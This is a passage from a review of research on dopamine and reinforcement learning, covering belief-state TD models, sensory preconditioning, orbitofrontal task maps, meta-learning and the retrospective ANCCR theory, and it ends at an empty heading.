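The effects of D1 and D2 neurons also depend on where in the striatum they lie. About a fifth of the striatum consists of striosomes, a winding network of patches within the larger matrix. Graybiel describes a second pair of direct and indirect pathways that start mostly in the striosomes and lead to the dopamine neurons of the SNc. In freely moving mice, stimulating the D1 neurons of this second pair reduced movement and lowered dopamine release in the striatum, while stimulating its D2 neurons increased movement. These effects are the reverse of those in the classical pathways, so an experiment that activates every D1 neuron in an area mixes two opposing influences.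 *A decision-space model explains context-specific decision-making* (Beck, Heaton and colleagues, 2025) presents a computer model in which striosomes adjust dopamine to select which features of a choice matter, such as its reward or its cost. The matrix then assigns a value to acting, through the direct pathway, and to refraining, through the indirect one. Researchers have yet to test how stimulating the striosomal pathways affects learning.

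## States, world models and the prefrontal cortex

In the actor-critic model, values and action preferences belong to states, so the prediction error depends on which state the learner believes it is in. In most of the experiments so far, a light or an odour made the state easy to identify, but often it is unclear. A mouse that finds no water at a spout may have been unlucky, or the spout may have stopped delivering water, and the spout looks the same in both cases.

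### Observed states, hidden states and beliefs

A state is observed if what the animal senses at that moment is enough to identify it, and hidden if it is not. When states are hidden, the animal can still use past events to judge how likely each one is, and these probabilities make up its belief. The best way to update a belief is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that this state would have produced the latest observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

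Suppose one of two ports gives water on 75 per cent of visits, the other never does, and the good port changes from time to time without warning. A mouse that is 95 per cent sure of the right-hand port goes there and gets nothing. That happens a quarter of the time if the right port is good and every time if the left port is good, so the mouse's belief in the right port should fall to

(0.95 × 0.25) / (0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.83

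A second failure on the right lowers the probability that the right port is the one giving water to 0.54, and a third lowers it to 0.23, ignoring the small chance that the ports switched between visits. The chance of water on the left rises from 0.04 to 0.13 after a single failure on the right, even though the mouse has not visited the left port. A simple model-free learner would change only the value of the port it had visited.

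A TD learner can use beliefs by averaging over the possible states:

V(b) = Σ b(s)V(s)

δ = r + γV(b′) − V(b)

Here b(s) is the probability the animal gives to state s, and b′ is its belief after the latest observation. Each state's value changes by αb(s)δ, so values change most for the states the animal thought most likely.

All of this requires the mouse to know that only one port is good at a time. That knowledge is part of a world model, which covers which states exist, which follow which, and what tends to happen in each. An animal can use its world model to plan, as the model-based rat does when it stops pressing for food that made it ill. It can also use the model only to infer its current state, and then rely on stored values for that state. A dopamine signal that reflects inference is therefore not evidence that the animal plans.

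### Dopamine responses that depend on beliefs

Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, compared two tasks in which mice smelled an odour and then received water after a delay that varied from trial to trial. In one task the water always came, and in the other it came on 90 per cent of trials. The later the water arrived, the less dopamine neurons responded to it in the first task and the more they responded in the second.

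If water is certain, a mouse that has waited a long time can expect it at any moment, so a late drop is hardly surprising. If a tenth of trials bring nothing, a long wait also suggests that no water is coming. The mouse starts out 90 per cent sure that it will get water. By the time water would have arrived on half of the rewarded trials, it should be 82 per cent sure, and by the time it would have arrived on nine tenths of them, only 47 per cent, so a drop that arrives then is more surprising.

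Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018), in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, repeated the experiment and tested whether late water was surprising only because mice are worse at timing long delays. They used another odour, after which any water always came at 2.8 seconds. Dopamine neurons responded less to this water than to water that arrived at 2.8 seconds in the variable condition, so poor timing cannot explain the result.

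In the same study, the researchers tested where the belief comes from by giving neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex an engineered receptor that let a drug silence them. Silencing these neurons abolished the rising pattern in the 90 per cent task but left the falling pattern in the 100 per cent task unchanged. Both tasks require a sense of time, but only the 90 per cent task requires the mouse to infer whether water is still coming, so this region seems to contribute the inference. There were only four mice in each task, and the drug did not change how they licked.

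Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, varied the amount of reward instead. Eleven mice smelled the same odour before each reward, which was 1 microlitre of sugar water in some blocks of five trials and 10 microlitres in others. After thousands of trials, the researchers added rare blocks with amounts in between. A learner with a single state would expect the average, 5.5, and its error would rise steadily with the size of the drop. A mouse that distinguishes a "small" state from a "big" state would first use the drop to judge which state it was in. If a first drop of 4 microlitres makes it 90 per cent sure of the small state, it will expect 1.9 next time, and another 4 will produce an error of +2.1. If a first drop of 8 makes it 90 per cent sure of the big state, it will expect 9.1, and another 8 will produce an error of −1.1.

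On the first trial of each block, when the mice could not yet know which kind of block it was, the dopamine response rose steadily with the size of the drop. On the second trial it no longer rose steadily, and only the model with beliefs reproduced this uneven pattern. The mice's behaviour changed in the same way. After the first trial, they licked more in anticipation if the intermediate drops were on the small side, and less if they were on the large side.

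In both experiments the mice got the reward whatever they did. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025) instead gave five mice a choice between two ports. As in the example above, one port gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and the other never did. The ports swapped roles after the mouse had collected between 7 and 23 rewards. The mice took about two and a half trials to move to the new good port, and a single unrewarded choice seldom made them leave a good port for long.

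A fast switch of this kind rules out the simplest reinforcement learner, but it does not prove that mice use Bayes' rule. Reinforcement learners that forget the unchosen option, or adjust their learning rate when outcomes become erratic, fitted the choices at least as well as the Bayesian models did. But the two Bayesian models better predicted dopamine release in the accumbens core. They improved on the simplest learner's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 81 and 119 units, while none of the alternatives improved on it by more than 23. After several rewards in a row, for example, the dopamine response to the next one shrank but never disappeared. The Bayesian models predicted this because a mouse using Bayes' rule would always keep some doubt about whether the port had switched. Most of the other learners predicted an error that shrank towards zero.

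*Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* reports that inference similarly influences accumbens dopamine in a two-armed task. Belief also matters when rewards start to arrive without their cue, which Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) examined in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. A commentary on their work, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that dopamine tracks errors the animal calculates from its beliefs, as TD learning requires.

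Samuel Gershman of Harvard is an author of all four of the studies by Starkweather, Babayan and Qü, and he has done much to develop the belief-state theory. It is therefore useful that a different group, in Oxford, reached a similar view of what dopamine reflects, although its conclusion about what dopamine does is much harder to reconcile with the standard account.

### Rewards that change choices without dopamine

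In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained 18 mice on a two-step task. A mouse first chose left or right. One choice lit an upper port on 80 per cent of trials and a lower port on the rest, and the other choice did the reverse. The mouse then poked the lit port, which sometimes gave water. In some blocks the upper port gave water 80 per cent of the time and the lower port 20 per cent, in others the odds were reversed, and in neutral blocks both ports gave water half the time.

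In a task where going left usually leads to the upper port and going right to the lower one, a mouse might go left, reach the lower port by chance, and get water. Simple reinforcement would make it go left again. But the water is evidence that the lower port is now the better one, and the mouse can usually reach that port by going right. The mice did tend to switch sides after a reward that followed an unusual transition.

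Dopamine reflected the same inference. If a mouse had just been rewarded at the upper port, its dopamine response to arriving at the lower one was smaller. A learner that stores a separate value for each port would not show this, because nothing had happened at the lower port to change its value. In the accumbens, a high value raised dopamine when the port lit up and lowered it when the outcome came, as a prediction error should, though this reversal was less clear in the VTA and dorsomedial striatum.

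The researchers then activated VTA dopamine neurons on a quarter of trials in seven mice. Stimulation just after the left or right choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice. Stimulation at the outcome, when natural dopamine changed most, had no effect on the next choice. The data were about 20 times more likely if this stimulation did nothing than if it acted like a water reward. Silencing dopamine neurons at the outcome in another seven mice also had no effect. Both manipulations were strong enough to change behavior in other tests, since the same mice would poke a port just to get the stimulation, and silencing made mice less likely to repeat an action in a simpler task.

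The researchers built a neural network to explain how this could happen. One part represented the prefrontal cortex and learned to predict the next observation from everything before it. Its connections were recurrent, so activity at one moment fed into the next and could carry information forward. The other part represented the basal ganglia and was an actor-critic that learned from reward prediction errors. The researchers then fixed all the connections. The network still adapted to each new block, because recent outcomes changed the activity in its prefrontal part, and the actor had already learned which action to take for each pattern of activity.

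This also explains why the timing of stimulation matters. A prediction error just after the mouse goes left strengthens going left. An error at the outcome, after the mouse pokes the lit upper port, strengthens poking that port when it is lit, which the mouse does anyway and which doesn't affect whether it goes left or right. In the simulation, as in the mice, stimulation affected choices when it came just after the mouse went left or right, but not when it came at the outcome.

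The mice had practised the task extensively, so dopamine may well have taught them how to do it. But the experiment rules out the idea that a dopamine burst after every reward adjusted their next choice. Something similar may be true of Bayer and Glimcher's monkeys, whose dopamine errors did not predict how they changed their timing. When reward changes behaviour and dopamine responds to reward, the dopamine response may not have caused the change in behaviour.

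### Errors that are not about value

A prediction error based on beliefs about the current state is still an error about reward. A more radical claim is that dopamine also signals errors in predicting events that have no value. The main test of this claim is sensory preconditioning.

Sensory preconditioning has three stages. First, a rat experiences two neutral cues in sequence, such as a tone (A) and then a clicking sound (B), without food. Next, the experimenter pairs B with food. Finally, A comes on alone, and the rat goes to the food port, although A has never been paired with food. The rat must have learned in the first stage that A leads to B, and later combined this with the knowledge that B leads to food.

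An ordinary TD learner cannot show sensory preconditioning. In the first stage there is no reward and every value is 0, so the error is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0, and cue A gains no value. In second-order conditioning, a new sound can gain value because the cue that follows it has already been paired with food. *Preconditioned cues have no value* describes sensory preconditioning as a good way to isolate model-based behaviour.

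In 2017 researchers tested whether dopamine could drive the learning in that first stage. They taught rats that cue A led to cue X, then presented A together with a new cue, C, before X. Because A already predicted X, the rats should have learned little about C, a form of blocking that involves no reward. On these trials the researchers used light to activate VTA dopamine neurons for two seconds as X began. They later paired X with sucrose pellets and tested C alone. The 18 stimulated rats went to the food port more often during C than during D, a cue trained the same way but with stimulation only between trials. In 19 rats without the light-sensitive protein, responses to C and D did not differ.

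The stimulation might still have given C a general value of its own. To check, the researchers paired the pellets with nausea for five of the stimulated rats, which then responded less to C than five others did. The rats had evidently learned to expect pellets when they heard C. In another experiment, silencing dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds across the change from one neutral cue to the next prevented normal preconditioning. The researchers acknowledged that their stimulation lasted longer than a natural burst, and that neutral cues evoke weaker dopamine responses than rewards do.

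Later work from the same laboratory tested the two explanations against each other. Rats respond less to a preconditioned cue after 48 pairings than after the usual 12, apparently because they overlearn the sequence. If dopamine added value, stimulating its release on every pairing should increase responding. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports that stimulation instead speeds up the overlearning, so responding falls.

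*Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* (Roughley, Marcus and Killcross, 2021) provides some support from a different laboratory. Drugs that block D1 or D2 receptors weakened rats' ability to learn to associate two neutral cues, which the researchers tested by later pairing one cue with a mild shock. But the drugs acted throughout the body for the whole session, so the results don't show that the brain needs a brief, well-timed dopamine signal. Learning might only require some dopamine to be present.

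Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, supplied the missing recording of dopamine during the valueless stage. They measured dopamine release in the accumbens core and dorsomedial striatum of 14 rats that heard A then B, and C then D. At first all four cues evoked dopamine, and the responses faded with repetition, as responses to novelty do. But they faded faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they could not.

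Two follow-up experiments in the accumbens tested whether prediction was responsible. In five new rats, the researchers reversed the order of the cues within each pair, and the response to B and D came back at once. In six others they swapped the partners, so that A led to D and C led to B. Every cue was familiar and came in its usual position, yet dopamine rose after B and D, now over several seconds. The response therefore depended on which sound the rat expected, not just on whether it expected one.

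When the researchers paired B with food, dopamine at the same sites showed the usual reward prediction errors, though less strongly in the dorsomedial striatum. In the final test, control rats went to the food port more during A than during C, but their dopamine responses to A and C were about the same. An earlier study had found that dopamine neurons fire more to A. The researchers suggest that dopamine release and neuron firing may differ here, or that their sensors missed a small difference. The control group in this test had only six rats.

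Changing the kind of reward can also produce an error without changing value. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) gave rats drops of grape or tropical punch drink, which the rats liked equally. When the researchers switched the flavour but not the number of drops, 30 presumed dopamine neurons fired more. Single neurons did not distinguish the two flavours, but a computer could identify the flavour from the pattern across all 30. It could do this only for drops whose flavour had just changed, and only in roughly the first ten trials after the change, so the pattern reflected the unexpected change in flavour rather than the flavour itself.

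Stalnaker and colleagues found something similar in brain scans of 23 people who smelled equally appealing sweet or savoury food odours. From midbrain activity, they could identify an unexpected odour about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, but they did no better than chance on the trials that followed. Neither result shows that the striatum uses such a pattern. The rat neurons also came from seven animals, and the researchers identified the neurons by spike shape and response to reward.

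### A generalised error or richer states

In 2018 Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Gershman proposed that dopamine carries a generalised prediction error, of which the reward error is a special case. Their learner predicts every feature of the world in the way that an ordinary TD learner predicts reward:

δⱼ = xⱼ + γMⱼ(next state) − Mⱼ(state)

Here xⱼ is the amount of feature j that has just appeared, and Mⱼ is the discounted future total of that feature that the learner expects from a state. If j is reward, Mⱼ is the value V and the equation gives the usual reward prediction error. If j is the clicking sound B, the first pairing of A with B gives an error of 1, because nothing predicted the sound. Once the rat has learned the sequence, the error is 0. Dopamine would then reflect the errors for many features at once.

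It is unclear how the brain combines these errors. When grape replaces punch, the grape gives an error of +1 and the missing punch gives −1. The two would cancel if simply added, yet the neurons fired more, perhaps because dopamine neurons can signal negative errors only over a small range. In a 2025 review of evidence from rats and people, Thorsten Kahnt and Schoenbaum also concluded that dopamine conveys much more than value.

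The alternative is to keep the single reward prediction error and assume that the animal has a richer representation of states. Gershman argued in 2017 that if an animal has probabilistic beliefs about how cues and outcomes are related, its ordinary reward prediction errors would match the dopamine responses to inferred value in sensory preconditioning. The same approach explains why animals are slow to learn about a cue they have often encountered without consequence.

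An ordinary reward prediction error, which is a single number, could also build the states themselves. *Representation learning with reward prediction errors* (Alexander and Gershman, 2021) simulates a brain in which each unit responds most strongly at a particular time after a cue. The error changes the weight that links the unit to the prediction, but it also shifts the unit's preferred time and widens or narrows its response. After training, the units cluster around the cue and the reward, with few in between. The same rule can shape representations of place and of categories.

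Richer states are enough to explain the belief experiments, where a single reward error fits the recordings well. They do not explain the first stage of preconditioning, when there is no reward to calculate an error from, unless neutral cues have value for the rat. New sounds might have value because they could provide useful information, or because earlier training had taught the rats that sounds often lead to food. Costa and colleagues doubt this, because rats will not work to turn on preconditioned cues. They also argue that dopamine responses to A and C should have grown during the first stage if the cues had been rewarding, but the responses shrank.

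On this question, the evidence favours the generalised error, but most of it comes from Schoenbaum's laboratory and its collaborators, and from small groups of rats. Costa and colleagues also accept that their results are compatible with dopamine signalling salience, provided that salience depends on what the animal failed to predict. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, concede that the original reward-error account is "probably too simple".

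### Value and task states in the orbitofrontal cortex

Both accounts need a part of the brain that keeps track of states and what follows from them. Researchers have looked for it mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes.

The orbitofrontal cortex first attracted attention as a place where the brain represents value. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is as likely to take one drop of juice A as three drops of juice B, a drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey, and the experimenter can put every offer on one scale. Some orbitofrontal neurons tracked the value of one of the offers, others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and a third group responded according to which juice the monkey chose, whatever the amount. Their activity did not depend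 on where the offers appeared or how the monkey moved to choose them, as one would expect of neurons that help to compare goods.

Brain scans suggest that people have a similar scale in the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues found that activity there rose with how much people valued money, snacks or small trinkets, and that the areas responding to each overlapped. Many researchers call this a common value signal, which lets someone compare a snack with cash. The scans pool the activity of many neurons, so they cannot show that the same neurons respond to the value of all three.

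In 2014 Robert Wilson and colleagues proposed that the orbitofrontal cortex is a map of the states in a task, and is needed most when the states are hidden. The proposal explains why damage to the region impairs some kinds of learning but not others. An animal can learn which of two pictures brings food by attaching a value to each picture. If the pictures then swap roles repeatedly, an animal that represents two hidden states, "left picture good" and "right picture good", can switch after a few errors, whereas an animal without them has to relearn the values every time. Early studies found that orbitofrontal damage slowed learning of these reversals, but later, more selective damage in macaques did not.

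A region that maps states could easily look like a region that codes value, because states differ in value and monkeys in a juice experiment have little else to keep track of. Costa and colleagues found evidence for the map when they silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex during the final test of preconditioning. The rats still showed the preference they had learned directly, for B, which had come before food, over D, which had not. But they no longer responded more to A than to C, which would have required inference, and the dopamine response to A in the accumbens was smaller.

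*A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2018) showed that such a map of task states may arise without careful wiring. Activity in recurrent networks is varied enough that different task states tend to evoke different patterns, so reward learning only has to train the connections that read them out.

Values in the orbitofrontal cortex may guide learning, although the juice experiments suggested that they guide choice. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, used a task for rats that separates the values an animal needs for choosing from those it needs for learning. Recording from the region and briefly silencing it both indicated that its values informed learning elsewhere in the brain and did not directly drive choice. This would be consistent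 with the region sending dopamine neurons a signal of expected reward.

### Learning to learn

If activity in the prefrontal cortex can adapt behaviour within a few trials, the prefrontal cortex must first have learned how to do so. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that dopamine drives this learning, through a process called meta-reinforcement learning.

Researchers trained recurrent networks on many versions of a task, such as choosing between two levers whose reward probabilities differed from version to version. At every step, a network received its last action and the reward that followed. A TD error, representing dopamine, gradually adjusted the connections across all the versions. The researchers then fixed the connections and gave the network a new pair of levers. It tried both and settled on the better one. Because its connections could not change, it was learning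 through its activity, using a fast procedure it had acquired during the slow training.

The training that makes this possible also builds in assumptions about the world. A network trained only on tasks where one of two levers is good at a time will treat a failure at one as evidence that the other is good. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, a 2024 review, notes a formal link to Bayesian inference, in which training gives the network its initial beliefs about what kind of task it will face. This would explain why dopamine errors appear to reflect the animal's inferences about its state, since they depend on predictions from a network that has learned to infer.

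The network that Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built works on the same two timescales as Wang's, but reward prediction errors don't train its cortex. Instead, the cortex learns by predicting what it will observe next, and only the basal ganglia learn from reward. If the cortex learns this way, an animal could acquire a model of the task without dopamine, unless dopamine also signals errors about neutral events, as the preconditioning experiments suggest.

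In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues tested whether the brain separates slow learning from fast learning. Mice chose between two options whose chances of reward occasionally reversed, and over many sessions they became better at adjusting from trial to trial. When the researchers blocked the synaptic changes in orbitofrontal cortex that depend on the enzyme CaMKII, the mice did not improve across sessions. Blocking these changes in expert mice did not stop them adjusting from trial to trial, but silencing the region's activity impaired their adjustments.

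The theory predicts this division, in which acquiring the skill requires synaptic change and using it requires activity. But the experiment did not manipulate dopamine, so it does not show whether dopamine prediction errors drive the slow changes. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) also links learning to learn with changes in how prefrontal activity unfolds over time.

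*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) compares such a network with neural recordings in more detail. The network, trained by meta-reinforcement learning, keeps its beliefs in its activity and learns which calculation to do next. The researchers applied it to an experiment in which macaques chose between two pictures that they had learned to associate with rewards. While a monkey was deciding, its orbitofrontal activity had switched back and forth between the value of the picture it would choose and the value of the other. The network showed the same alternation.

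## Prospective and retrospective learning

The learners described so far all start from a state and correct their prediction of what will follow it. An animal could instead start from a reward and look back for what came before it. *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay in The Transmitter from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory, gives the example of someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant, searches their memory for a likely cause, and then avoids the restaurant. Namboodiri's group has built a rival theory of dopamine on this idea.

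### Contingency in two directions

If shocks come as often without a tone as with it, an animal does not freeze when it hears the tone, however many shocks have accompanied it. Learning depends on contingency, the extent to which the cue changes the chance of the outcome. A common measure is the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(reward | cue) − P(reward | no cue)

The vertical bar means "given". If a reward follows 75 per cent of cues and also comes on 25 per cent of occasions without a cue, ΔP is 0.5.

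P(reward | cue) is prospective, because it describes what follows the cue. The retrospective probability, P(cue | reward), describes what came before the reward. In an example from Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a cue comes before every reward, but a reward follows only 10 per cent of the cues. The prospective probability is therefore 10 per cent and the retrospective probability is 100 per cent. Bayes' rule links them:

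P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If the cue comes 100 times in a session and the reward 10 times, the last two terms give 10/100. Multiplying this by the retrospective probability of 100 per cent gives a prospective probability of 10 per cent. An animal that stored the retrospective probability but not the prospective one could work out the latter if it also knew how often cues and rewards occur.

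Experimenters can change one probability without changing the other. Suppose they add 10 rewards without a cue. The cue now precedes half of the 20 rewards, so the retrospective probability falls to 50 per cent, but the prospective probability is still 0.5 × 20/100, or 10 per cent. If they instead stop giving rewards, the prospective probability falls to zero, but the retrospective probability stays at 100 per cent because every reward so far has followed the cue.

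### How ANCCR works

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) presents a theory called "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", or ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"). In this theory, every event leaves an eligibility trace, a fading memory of the event. When a reward arrives, the learner measures the strength of each cue's trace. It averages these measurements over many rewards and subtracts the trace's overall average strength. The result, the retrospective contingency, is positive if the cue precedes the reward more often than expected by chance.

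If a cue's trace averages 0.8 at rewards and 0.1 overall, the retrospective contingency is 0.7. The learner uses Bayes' rule to convert this into a prospective contingency, which is 0.07 if cues are ten times as frequent as rewards. The net contingency is a weighted average of the two, or 0.385 if they have equal weight. Once the net contingency passes a threshold, the learner adds the link "cue causes reward" to its map of causes, and later learns the delay between them.

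The last step adjusts the net contingency to account for causes the learner already knows. According to the theory, dopamine signals the adjusted value, which indicates whether an event is a "meaningful causal target", an event whose causes are worth learning. Sucrose is meaningful from the start, and a cue becomes meaningful once the animal has linked it to sucrose. In this theory, dopamine controls whether the animal learns about an event's causes, a role closer to the learning rate proposed by Coddington and colleagues than to an error in value.

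The adjustment also makes the signal resemble a prediction error. A reward that a known cue explains produces a smaller signal than an unexplained one, and an omitted reward produces a negative signal. In simulations, ANCCR reproduced blocking, over-expectation and the effects of reward size and probability. Most of the classic evidence for the prediction-error hypothesis therefore cannot distinguish between the two theories.

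### Tests designed to separate the theories

Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core of mice in 11 tests where they expected ANCCR and conventional TD models to give different predictions. The table lists the main tests.

| Experience of the mice | Prediction of conventional TD models | Dopamine response |
|---|---|---|
| Sucrose at random times, for mice that had never had it | Response to sucrose shrinks slightly with experience | Grew in all eight mice |
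| A longer wait than usual before a random drop | Smaller response to the drop | Larger response |
| Delay from tone to sucrose lengthened from 3 to 9 seconds | Smaller response to the tone, and a dip at 3 seconds | No significant change and no dip |
| Tone without sucrose (extinction) | Response to the tone disappears as licking does | Response outlasted the licking |
| A second tone before the first tone's sucrose has arrived | Dip at the second tone | Smaller rise at the second tone |
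| Two tones in sequence, with dopamine neurons silenced from the second tone until the sucrose | No learning, and a dip at the first tone | Rise at the first tone, and every mouse learned |

The growing dopamine response to randomly delivered sucrose is especially hard to reconcile with TD learning, because a completely unexpected reward should produce the largest error the first time. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so learning to like sucrose probably does not explain the growth.

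Whether the other results conflict with TD learning depends more on the model's assumptions. When the researchers added sucrose between trials, the response to the tone fell faster than in extinction. A TD model predicts no change only if it assumes that the time between trials has no value. Unlike Amo and colleagues, the researchers found no gradual backward shift of dopamine, but a TD learner with a long eligibility trace would not show one either. Such a learner might also explain the silencing result, because the silencing stopped at the reward, so the burst there could still have taught the mice about both tones.

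### Learning and the time between rewards

If learning advances with each pairing of cue and reward, more pairings in an hour should produce more learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested this in thirsty mice that heard a quarter-second tone shortly before a drop of sucrose. One group had 50 trials a day with 60 seconds between them, and the other had six a day with 600 seconds between them.

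The first group began to lick in anticipation after an average of 94 pairings, and the second after 8.8. Both groups therefore needed about an hour and a half of training, and the extra pairings did not help the first group learn sooner. Dopamine responses to the tone emerged after 36 and 3.6 pairings, respectively. Groups with intervals of 30 and 300 seconds fitted the same pattern, in which learning per reward was proportional to the time between rewards. The pattern did not hold at an interval of an hour, when mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

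The researchers tested several simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly as the original 60-second group, so a small daily number of rewards was not enough to speed learning. Keeping such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not speed it much either. Extra tones during the 600-second interval did not slow learning, and two drops of chocolate milk slowed it only a little, so learning speed seems to depend mostly on the interval between rewards of the same kind.

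ANCCR explains the proportional rule through Bayes' rule. To combine the retrospective probability with the rates of cues and rewards, the learner must estimate them all over the same stretch of past experience. If that stretch is an hour, a learner rewarded every minute updates the retrospective probability 60 times, while one rewarded every ten minutes updates it only six times, so each of the six updates must count ten times as much. A TD model that assigned value to the time between trials could not reproduce the pattern. It came much closer when the researchers made its learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, but they object that nothing in TD learning requires this.

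Some theories of timing also predict that animals learn more from widely spaced trials. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, argue that learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when reward will come. They measure this as the rate of reward during the cue divided by the overall rate. If food comes every 10 seconds during a tone but every 100 seconds overall, the ratio is 10. Longer gaps between trials lower the overall rate and so raise the ratio.

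Partial reinforcement can distinguish this idea from ANCCR. If the experimenter leaves out half the rewards, both rates halve and their ratio stays the same, so an animal should need as many rewards as before. But the time between rewards doubles, so under the proportional rule the animal should need only half as many. Burke and colleagues played tones 60 seconds apart and gave mice sucrose after half of them. The mice that learned needed 45 rewards. The proportional rule predicted 44, and a rule based on the time between cues predicted 91. When only a tenth of the tones were followed by sucrose, dopamine responses to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards.

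Prediction errors may still have a place in a theory of timing. Gershman (2025) shows in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning* that an error-correcting rule much like Rescorla and Wagner's can estimate rates of reward. The main change is that the animal responds when the estimated rate during the cue is high compared with the background rate, so the gap between trials matters even though the learning rule is conventional. Hamou, Gershman and Reddy (2025) also try to combine the two kinds of theory in *Reconciling time and prediction error theories of associative learning*. Any such theory will have to explain the partial-reinforcement result, which Burke and colleagues regard as incompatible with existing accounts based on ratios of time.

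### Erasing a memory

Extinction, in which the cue appears without the reward, stops an animal from responding but does not erase what it learned. When rewards return, the animal relearns much faster than it first learned. A TD learner with a single value for the cue cannot explain this, because that value has fallen to zero. Hidden-context models, also called latent cause models, add separate states for "the cue brings reward" and "the cue brings nothing", so the animal switches between two memories. In ANCCR, the animal needs only one retrospective memory, which survives extinction because no reward arrives to change it. The model therefore predicts that rewards without the cue will erase this memory.

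Jeong and colleagues tested this prediction in a 2026 study. Mice first learned that each of two tones, A and B, brought sucrose half the time. One group then heard only A, without sucrose, until they stopped licking in response. A second group also heard A without sucrose, but mixed with trials in which B still brought sucrose half the time. Next, both groups heard both tones without sucrose, and finally both tones again brought sucrose half the time. The first group resumed licking in response to A within a few trials. The second group relearned A about as slowly as it had first learned it, and 40 per cent of its mice never relearned it.

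Only one of the hidden-context models that the researchers simulated reproduced this difference. In that model, the rewarded B trials make the mouse infer that the original context still holds, so it overwrites its original memory of A instead of forming a new one. The researchers therefore separated the two experiences in a third group. These mice heard only A, without sucrose, for five days, like the first group, and on later days heard only B, with sucrose half the time. According to hidden-context models, the mice should have stored their memory of A during the first five days, so later B trials could not change it. According to ANCCR, each reward after B should weaken the link between A and reward. The mice relearned B quickly but A slowly, as ANCCR predicted.

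Dopamine activity at the time of reward seems necessary for this effect. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward on B trials, mice later relearned A quickly. Adding sucrose without a tone slowed relearning of both A and B. Rats showed the effect only for the cue paired with the type of reward the researchers used.

Whether the memory is gone is harder to establish. An animal with no memory of A should learn about it as easily as a new animal, so a lost memory alone would not explain why some mice never relearned A. They may have learned something else during the B trials, perhaps that sucrose comes after B and not after A. The researchers suggest that mice become more hesitant about a link they have unlearned. But slow relearning alone cannot distinguish an erased memory from a new one that interferes with it.

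### The case for looking forward

Qian and colleagues devised an experiment in which the retrospective probability changed equally in two groups of mice. Both groups learned that odour A was followed by water 75 per cent of the time. They then received extra water on trials that had previously been blank, one group without warning and the other after a new odour, C. In both groups, A now preceded only half of all rewards, and ΔP for A fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

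Only the mice that received water without warning licked less in response to A. Their dopamine response to A also fell much more than the other group's. ANCCR predicted similar responses in the two groups, and none of the 21,000 parameter combinations the researchers tried produced the observed pattern.

A TD model with beliefs did produce it. The model has two states for the gap between trials, one early and one late, and the mouse becomes more confident that it is in the late state as the gap goes on. The error at odour A is the discounted value of what follows A minus the value of the late state just before it. If water can arrive without warning, the late state becomes more valuable, so the error at odour A is smaller. If odour C always announces the extra water, the water is always at least a few seconds away, so discounting makes the late state less valuable than when the water is unannounced.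 A recurrent network trained with TD errors on only the sequence of odours and rewards developed similar states and also matched the data.

Jeong and colleagues replied in their 2026 study that mice may generalise between cues that are followed by the same reward. If a mouse treats odours A and C partly as one cue, an odour still precedes every reward in the group that received C, which keeps the link between A and water from weakening as much. Water without any odour weakens both this link and the general link between odours and water. With this addition, ANCCR can reproduce the difference between the groups. They note as evidence that Qian's mice learned about the second odour unusually quickly, and that their own mice were slower to stop licking to A when B was still followed by sucrose. The explanation is plausible, and Qian's trained network also represented A and C in nearly the same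 way.

Another experiment on contingency does not favor either theory. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, found dopamine responses in rats that ANCCR could explain. Qian and colleagues then showed that their belief model and their network could explain the same responses.

### Can any result refute TD learning?

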